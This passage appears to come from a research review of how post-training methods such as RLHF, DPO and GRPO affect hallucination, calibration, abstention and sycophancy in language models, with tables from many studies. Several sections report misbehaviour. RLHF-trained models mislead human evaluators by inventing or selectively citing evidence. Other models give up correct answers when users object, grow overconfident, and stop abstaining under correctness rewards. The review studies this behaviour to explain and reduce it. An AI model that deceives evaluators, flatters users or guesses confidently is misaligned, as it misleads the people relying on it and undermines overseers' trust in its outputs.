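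The first term trains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher when it comes with high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected answer higher when it comes with low confidence. The method uses the preferred answer as a stand-in for the correct one, so it needs no correctness labels. If raters preferred a convincing error, the reward model would learn to score that error higher when it comes with high confidence.

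PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, obtains a score r for what remains, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores. If the model stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns a reward of 1.9 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.2 if it stated 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%, so in this case high confidence lowers the reward.

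The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: right | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | TruthfulQA: right | TruthfulQA: calibration error |
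|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 41.1% | 46.1 points |
| PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 46.5% | 42.5 points |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 44.1% | 54.8 points |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 47.0% | 39.9 points |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 44.6% | 34.9 points |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in their results for this model, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, which cover six test sets with and without reasoning. This seems to be mainly because accuracy rose. For Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, PPO changed calibration error by less than two points on most tests.

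The third row of the table is better evidence of harm. In that run, some training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the biased reward model could reward high scores directly. On CommonsenseQA, the model got 22.5% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 22.2 points. These numbers can be this close only if the model rated nearly every answer 10 out of 10. PPO-M used the same prompts with a corrected reward model and cut the calibration error to 12.1 points, so the biased reward model caused much of the overconfidence.

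The corrections had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to a range of conversational prompts out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

PPO-M and PPO-C improved calibration but did much less to help separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 58% after ordinary PPO, 56% after PPO-M and 58% after PPO-C, where 50% is chance level. The improvement in calibration must therefore have come mostly from lower confidence on all answers. The PPO-C formula also has a flaw in principle. Its adjustment is proportional to the stated confidence minus 0.5, so the expected reward is highest at 100% confidence when the expected score is above average and at 0% when it is below average,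 never at an intermediate value such as 70%.

Adding the PPO-M loss to DPO worked better in this respect. For Mistral 7B, calibration error on TruthfulQA fell from 29.1 to 10.4 points, and the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 57% to 62%. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reduced the error to 21.2 points, so the new loss accounts for only part of the gain.

### Persuasion without accuracy

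Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. Thirty-five paid evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which option was right.

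After RLHF with the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. With the task-specific reward, this figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

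Some of the persuasion came from fabrication. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model defended wrong answers by selecting evidence misleadingly or inventing it. The model had to choose an option with or without the training, so the share of wrong choices barely changed. But its argument for a wrong choice could contain new false claims, which a test that scores only the final answer would miss.

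The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to depend heavily on the model's argument. Evaluators with more time might catch more of the errors. But developers also collect preferences from people in a hurry. And on programming tasks, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, the share of wrong programs they approved also rose, by 18.3 percentage points. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to long passages.

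Training a model to sound friendlier can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions required all factual details to stay the same, but the models became less accurate and more sycophantic. *Nature* published the work in 2026 under a more cautious title, which adds the word "can". Given the instructions, false statements in the rewritten answers are an unlikely cause of the lower accuracy. However, the instructions also asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, which is close to teaching the models to agree.

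Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the grading criteria can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that followed these criteria, and again with a judge that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed with users an average of 39.9% of the time with the first judge and 36.9% with the second. The rate was higher with the first judge for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions. A neutral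 judge produced 37.9%, so the criteria account for little of the wrongful agreement.

Optimizing for a reward model with a known weakness doesn't always make that weakness worse in the language model. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, compared with taking a single answer. However, some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

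### The same algorithm with factual preferences

Nothing in preference optimization requires the preferred answer to be the more confident or agreeable one. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β[log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability before this stage of training. The formula has no term for truth or confidence. Suppose A is "It is Belmopan" and B is "It may be Punta Gorda". Training raises the probability of the confident error relative to the hedged right answer, and swapping the labels reverses the effect.

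Preference optimization can reduce fabrication or add to it, depending on how developers choose the winning answer. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs in which the more factual answer wins, and found that training on them with DPO reduced factual errors. Kang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, using conservative reward models.

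*FLAME* (2024) shows how to choose the preferred answer without human raters. A base model wrote ten biographies of each person, 4,950 in all. An automatic measure called FActScore estimated what share of the claims in each biography was true. Every two biographies of the same person with different scores became a training pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead starts from ordinary preference data and uses true-or-false labels to correct pairs in which the less factual answer is preferred.

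Long answers usually mix true and false claims, so a single label for the whole answer is imprecise. If the preferred answer has eight true sentences out of ten and the rejected answer has only five, ordinary DPO also promotes the two false sentences in the first and discourages the five true ones in the second. *Mask-DPO* (2025) excludes such sentences from the training signal, so the model learns only from true sentences in preferred answers and false sentences in rejected ones.

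*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that DPO on factual preferences produces much shorter answers, because a model can make a larger share of its claims true by making fewer claims. The paper therefore uses only pairs whose answers differ by no more than about 10% in length and by more than 10 percentage points in the share of claims that are true. Without such a check, an apparent gain in accuracy could come partly from leaving out detail.

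These methods also replace human raters with automatic checkers, which make mistakes too. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) therefore combines several measures to choose the preference pairs. Summaries are an easier case, because a checker can compare them with the source text. For facts a model must recall from memory, the checker needs a reliable reference such as Wikipedia. Pairs chosen for accuracy also don't teach a model to abstain unless some include abstentions.

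## Experiments on rewarding only the correct final answer

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are usually trained with a correctness reward after SFT. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, call this the "de facto pipeline" for companies' flagship reasoning models. Under the usual 0–1 reward, a model gets 0 for admitting ignorance, so this stage may weaken any habit of abstaining it learned earlier. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model can make false claims in its reasoning and still receive the full reward if the answer is right.

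### How one reward reaches every word

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It handles each question in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, often eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward R of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm works out each attempt's advantage, A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.
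4. Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go.

If a fraction p of the attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). These are 2.65 and −0.38 when one attempt in eight is right, and 0.38 and −2.65 when seven are. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

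When only a correct final answer earns a reward, an abstention has the same advantage as a wrong answer. GRPO therefore discourages abstaining whenever another attempt in the group is right. It affects questions the model never gets right only if the model generalizes the habit of answering from other questions.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that 0–1 rewards cause fabrication in three ways. When right answers are rare, updates are noisy. The model also has to keep varying its answers to find the right ones, which produces more false ones. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't move it away from that answer. The third argument is the most convincing, but it only explains why training might fail to correct a confident error that the model already makes.

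### False claims inside rewarded answers

Step 4 applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers "Mount Everest", but its reasoning first says that the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 meters tall, then retracts both claims. GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the retracted claims.

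To find out whether models learn such claims, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 3,609 questions from each of two data sets. For TriviaQA, they started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, which has questions about stories and articles, they started from base models. They trained these on the texts, taught them the answer format with SFT and then applied GRPO.

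During training, they took attempts with right final answers and had GPT-4.1-mini pick out a false claim from each, checking it against the story or the web. A manual check of 200 TriviaQA claims found that 98% were indeed false. GPT-4.1-mini then turned each claim into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?", with the false claim and three other plausible options. The researchers put these questions to versions of the model saved at eight points during training, as well as to the starting model. A claim's memorization score is

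average recall after the claim was rewarded − recall just before

where recall means choosing the false claim. They calculated the same score for false claims from 1,000 questions that the models never trained on, and for claims from attempts with wrong final answers, which GRPO discourages. In a second version of the test, "None of the above" replaced one of the options. The table gives average changes across the six models, in percentage points.

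| Source of the false claim | Choosing it: QuALITY | Choosing it: TriviaQA | "None of the above": QuALITY | "None of the above": TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with right answers | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Questions not used in training | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Attempts with wrong answers | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |

Across both data sets, recall of rewarded false claims rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for claims that received no training signal. Recall of rewarded claims rose for every model on both data sets. It didn't rise for claims from the same kind of training question when the final answer was wrong (third row), which is strong evidence that the reward is responsible.

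GRPO gives a sentence no less credit when a later one contradicts it. On TriviaQA, claims the model retracted scored about 3.8 on average and claims it let stand about 3.9, a difference that wasn't statistically significant for any model. About 13% of the labels for retracted claims and 9% of the others were wrong, but errors at those rates would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth.

Memorization was generally strongest on the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because GRPO gives larger advantages to rare successes. If only one of eight attempts is correct, a false claim in that attempt gets seven times the weight it would get in a correct attempt if seven of the eight were correct. The effect lasted through a second pass over the data and was about as large with PPO. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced it by only half a point, though the penalty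 was small.

### What the multiple-choice test can show

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that picks a false claim from a list may never produce it unprompted. Just before the reward, the models already chose the false claim about 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Training therefore strengthened claims the models already favored. To approximate free answers more closely, they measured the probability of generating each claim in response to its question. After the reward, this probability rose sharply for the rewarded claims but not for the others. But they report only the change, and a claim can become several times more probable and still almost never appear.

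Choices of "None of the above" fell by an average of 7.23 points, but this was a listed option, so the fall doesn't show that the models wrote "I don't know" less often. Most of the questions had no true option, so "None of the above" was usually the right answer, and choosing it meant recognizing that the other options were false. In this version of the test, the memorized claim gained only about 3.7 points, so roughly half of the lost choices must have gone to other options, though the two figures use slightly different baselines. The models seem to have become more willing to pick any answer on these topics, which is closer to guessing than to memorizing one claim.

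There is also a little evidence that the models forgot facts. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. The models chose it 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass through the data, while choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14. These numbers are small, and accuracy on ordinary test questions rose after two passes, by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA. The same training therefore improved the models' test accuracy while teaching them false claims about other things. The experiment doesn't show whether their free answers contained more false statements overall.

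### Checking the reasoning too

Li and Ng propose a remedy that would act directly on this mechanism. Their method, FSPO, uses an automatic checker to compare each sentence of the reasoning with reference passages from Wikipedia. GRPO then pushes down the probability of tokens in sentences that the passages contradict, even when the final answer is right, and pushes up the probability of tokens in sentences that the passages support, even when the final answer is wrong. The overall reward also includes the sentences' average factuality score.

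Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B on 2,000 factual questions with supporting passages and 8,000 math problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38% to 58%, and accuracy on grade-school math rose from 65% to 90%. On HaluEval, where the model must decide which of two answers is factual, accuracy rose from 48% to 83%. The base model scored no better than chance on that test, so the gain may partly reflect learning how to do the task. FSPO also beat ordinary GRPO on the same data, which is a fairer comparison. They didn't measure whether the model memorized fewer of its own false claims.

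The method needs reference passages for every factual question, and checking each sentence of a long chain of reasoning takes a lot of work. Atmakuru and Goyal also argue that penalizing every false sentence could discourage a model from proposing an idea, rejecting it and trying another, which is a way of reasoning that works well in mathematics.

### Questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured abstention more directly by asking models unanswerable questions. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, using PPO and a 0–1 reward. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

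After training, all four models abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On math problems with missing or contradictory information, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The paper's headline figure is a relative drop of more than 80%, but the models already answered most unanswerable questions before training, abstaining no more than about 20% of the time on average.

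One of the three sets contained factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Abstention fell on this set too, even though the training data were all mathematics. This is further evidence that a habit of answering can spread to questions where guessing never helps.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The first figure in each table cell is for ordinary training with a correctness reward, and the second is for training with the replacements.

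| Model | Abstains on unanswerable math | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Grade-school math right | Competition math (AMC 2023) right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

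Most of the losses in accuracy were below 5 points, but they reached 10 on the set of only 40 competition problems. Some of the loss may come from flawed data. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of those the researchers checked were faulty, so training may have rewarded abstaining on some solvable problems.

More seriously, Shi, Zhao and Song included no factual questions that have answers. They conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but a model that abstained on nearly every factual question would also score 99%. Recognizing that a problem lacks information is also different from recognizing that one doesn't know a person's birthday. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also adds unanswerable questions to GRPO, and rewards a useful clarification after the abstention.

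### Better recall from reasoning and from the reward

Reasoning also helps models recall facts they have stored, which complicates the case against training models to reason. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. All three answered more factual questions correctly with reasoning on, although most of the questions needed no logical steps.

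Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. With reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed any statement that revealed the answer and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off, and it again answered correctly.

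The facts a model recalls while reasoning can also be false. On SimpleQA, attempts reached the right answer 41.4% of the time when all their intermediate facts were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this gap exists because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap seems to remain between attempts at the same question. False claims in the reasoning can therefore make the current answer less likely to be right, as well as do harm through later training.

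*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that models have stored but can't recall directly, but only 5% to 15% of the facts they haven't stored.

Correctness rewards can improve recall even without reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied GRPO to three models that had to answer immediately, and removed test questions about facts in the training data. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23% to 37% for OLMo 2 7B and from 21% to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models found the right answer in one or two attempts about as often as the original models did in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up, so training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to recall.

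Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not abstention rates, so some of the gain could come from models guessing on questions they used to decline. Guessing probably isn't the main cause, because SFT on the same questions also trains a model to always answer, and it raised accuracy on Natural Questions by less than 3 points.

Training on the hardest questions helped most in this experiment, whereas Atmakuru and Goyal found such questions the most harmful. Questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training made up about 18% of the data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Both results make sense if GRPO strongly reinforces whatever a rare successful attempt contains. In this experiment, a successful attempt contained little more than the right answer, so there was no reasoning in which false claims could also be reinforced. Training factual recall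 without written reasoning might therefore keep much of the benefit and avoid the memorized errors, but neither study compared training with and without it.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning and raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 70.0%. The reasoning didn't look consistently better afterwards, and they remark that the model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately". On SimpleQA, where the model rarely knows the answer, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Yang and colleagues also found no meaningful gain on SimpleQA.

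## Comparing released models before and after each training stage

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, often in a small model. Developers run all the training stages in sequence on much larger and more varied data, where the effects could add up or cancel out. A few developers publish a checkpoint (a copy of the model) from after each stage, so anyone can ask every checkpoint the same questions.

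### InstructGPT and GPT-4

In the earliest comparison, from 2022, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text. Labelers checked the models' answers to prompts that customers had written for models that follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. If a model continues a text instead of summarizing it, it will add material even if it isn't prone to fabricate.

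Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models' answers from memory on TruthfulQA. In their introduction, they report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the gain "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

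These results are some evidence against the claim that training for helpfulness always teaches fabrication, because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training. It asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

OpenAI's choice to run SFT for 16 epochs could still have caused forgetting. Loss on held-out examples was lowest after one epoch, but longer training kept improving the scores from the reward model and from people. Such scores can improve even as a model forgets facts. In the Alpaca experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, a judge rated the answers highest after accuracy on known facts had already dropped.

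OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after all of its fine-tuning. The two versions were about equally accurate, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned model did much better, though OpenAI hadn't checked whether the fine-tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions.

Fine-tuning made GPT-4 more reliable about common misconceptions, but it also made the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were right. OpenAI took the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, grouped the options by probability, and checked how often each group was right. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but OpenAI reported that fine-tuning "hurts calibration significantly".

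### Which stage makes models overconfident

The GPT-4 comparison covers all of the fine-tuning at once. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages with three models from one family: the base model Mistral 7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. It measures confidence in an answer's meaning, so "Punta Gorda" and "It's Punta Gorda" count as the same answer. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

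The proposed explanation is mathematical. Pretraining and SFT use what statisticians call a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If an answer is right in 60% of the cases that look alike to the model, the average loss

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

is lowest at p = 0.6. DPO's loss depends on how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For any single pair it keeps falling as that gap widens, so its lowest point generally isn't at p = 0.6.

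This is consistent with Gao's argument that imitation makes a model sound too sure. A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even if a user can't infer them from a single unhedged answer like "It is Belmopan."

SFT can also change the probabilities. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the gap in log-probability between each model's two most probable options. Fine-tuning made this gap between two and twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four sets. On MMLU, the finished models gave their most probable option a median probability of at least 89%, well above their accuracy. The gap grew at every stage in OLMo 2, while in Tülu 3 it grew during SFT and DPO and then stayed the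 same.

### Questions that call for abstention

A model with overconfident probabilities needn't give more wrong answers, because it could still abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. The questions fall into six kinds: those nobody can answer, those with a false premise, those whose answer may have changed since training, matters of opinion, those with missing context, and those whose intent is unclear. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give, stating the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

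A language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Replies that expressed uncertainty or pointed out missing information also counted as abstentions. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. A model that never answered anything would get perfect recall, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models did abstain, they were usually right to.

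The comparison of training stages used Tülu 3, starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Both abstention and accuracy tended to improve through SFT and DPO on most kinds of question. This is evidence against the idea that these stages always push models to answer when they should abstain, because that would have reduced abstention.

Abstention did fall sharply during SFT on questions with missing context, ending below the base model's level. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. This would fit the experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which the training answers to unfamiliar questions determined whether a model guessed or abstained. A model that has seen few examples of pointing out missing context may answer these questions like any others.

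Abstention also fell between the DPO checkpoint and the final one, after training that rewarded correct answers in mathematics and compliance with instructions that a program can check. Results for the 70B version were consistent with this. Shi, Zhao and Song found the same effect in a quite different kind of study, in which they trained models on mathematics with a 0–1 reward.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the models they were fine-tuned from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on, and often invented information that the questions left out. Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its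 abstention stayed about the same on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and got worse on another.

The 24% drop is weaker evidence about correctness rewards than it looks, because both reasoning models learned by SFT on reasoning written by other models. The result therefore mainly concerns imitation of reasoning models. Imitation may have passed on a habit that the original models got from their rewards, or it may have created the habit.

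The models retained some ability to notice a problem. They expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A prompt describing when to abstain also led both reasoning models and others to abstain more often, without making their abstentions much less accurate.

Most questions in AbstentionBench, like the unanswerable problems used by Shi, Zhao and Song, have no definite answer for anyone, so they don't test whether a model abstains when it lacks a fact.

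### Three stages of OLMo 3

Biographies are a better test of guessing because the facts exist and the model may not have learned them. Becker and colleagues ran their test of 500 biographies on three checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B.

| Checkpoint | Abstentions (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 10,500 |
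| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 6,200 |
| After correctness-reward training | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 4,500 |

The last column follows from the two before it. The DPO checkpoint made about 40% fewer unsupported claims than the SFT checkpoint while stating more supported facts in total, so preference optimization does not always increase fabrication. Abstention rose again in the last stage, whereas in Tülu 3 it fell. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because both the training recipes and the tests differ.

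Nearly all of the reduction in unsupported claims after DPO came from the model attempting fewer biographies. The biographies it did write averaged about 17 supported claims, up from about 9, but still had about 21 unsupported ones. The 300 people it still wrote about were probably the better-known ones, and the SFT checkpoint may well have made fewer than 21 unsupported claims about each of them, so DPO could even have added errors to those biographies.

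The test on subjects from real chatbot conversations supports this reading. These subjects were more familiar to the models, which rarely abstained, with 7 abstentions in 500 after SFT, 25 after DPO and 29 at the end. The share of claims that were supported barely moved, from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%. DPO added both supported and unsupported claims to the answers, so the number of unsupported claims rose from roughly 2,000 to 2,300 before falling back to about 2,000 at the end.

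Low abstention after SFT doesn't seem to be specific to OLMo's data. When Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on the Open Assistant answers, it abstained on 3 of the 500 biographies. The base version of Qwen 3 4B abstained on only one after training on the much larger SFT data from Tülu 3, while Alibaba's finished version abstained on 243. Becker and colleagues warn that the Qwen comparison isn't controlled, but like the OLMo results, it suggests that much of the abstention in finished models comes from stages after SFT.

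The increase from 9 to 200 abstentions could come from OLMo's preference data, if that data often ranked an honest "I don't know" above an invented answer. The table has no row for the base model, so it doesn't show whether SFT created the guessing or only failed to remove it.

### Right answers that models give up

A model can also give the right answer first, then switch to a false one because the user objects. Yao and colleagues report that earlier studies disagreed about whether this kind of sycophancy starts in pretraining, SFT or preference optimization. They attribute much of the disagreement to two differences in measurement.

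One is that a change of answer depends on how firmly the model held it. Call the model's own answer a and the suggested answer x. The model's lead before the suggestion is

lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2. A base model that favors its own answer by 2.7 to 1 has a lead of 1, so it switches. A fine-tuned model with a lead of 5 favors its answer by about 148 to 1, and still favors it by 20 to 1 after the same push. The fine-tuned model looks more resistant, although the suggestion moved both models equally. Yao and colleagues therefore compared models on questions where they had similar leads.

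The other difference is when the claim appears. If the prompt already contains a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", base models move towards it too, and they move further when it comes from a professor than from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues found that base models and their finished versions ranked such sources in the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons. Much of the effect doesn't depend on the source, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

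Models behaved differently when the user objected to their answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and no alternative. Three base models kept answering in the required format. They gave up a right answer on no more than about 20% of questions at nearly every level of firmness, and almost never on the fifth of questions where their lead was largest. The finished models gave up more than half of their least firmly held right answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

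When the user's second message named a wrong option, the finished models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed their answer on only 12% to 52%. The errors after the second message didn't come from forgetting, because the models had just given the right answer.

SFT seems to introduce the tendency to give up right answers. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint did this more often than any other, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final model. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which is consistent with the tendency starting earlier in training. But the evidence for SFT in particular is thin, because only Tülu 3 allows a direct comparison before and after SFT. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering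 with a letter in the second turn.

The test also uses only single-letter answers, given without reasoning, from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models that write out their reasoning may respond differently to an objection.

### Released models in late 2026

For the strongest current models, outsiders can usually test only the finished product. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions about business, the humanities and social sciences, science, health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as

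wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate differs from risk. Before fine-tuning, the model in the ten-question example got half of its answers right, but its hallucination rate would have been 100% because it never abstained.

The lowest rate on the test is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra's figure means that when it failed to give a right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right.

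Astra's hallucination rate isn't the highest among leading models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and abstained or been partly right on the other 10%. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%, or 22 of the 32 percentage points it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

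Which of these two models is better depends on how harmful errors are. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses w points, Fable scores about 68 − 22w per hundred questions and Carbon about 59 − 5w. Fable scores higher when w is below roughly 0.5, and Carbon does when w is above that. Someone who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer Fable despite its much higher hallucination rate.

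Results have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The best score is now 54, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Companies' relative strengths have also changed. At launch, Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, whereas Fable 5.1 does well because it answers many questions correctly.

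Artificial Analysis reasonably describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but the formula counts every wrong answer, including false claims the model makes with high certainty. The rate also doesn't show whether the model once knew the right answer and lost it during fine-tuning.

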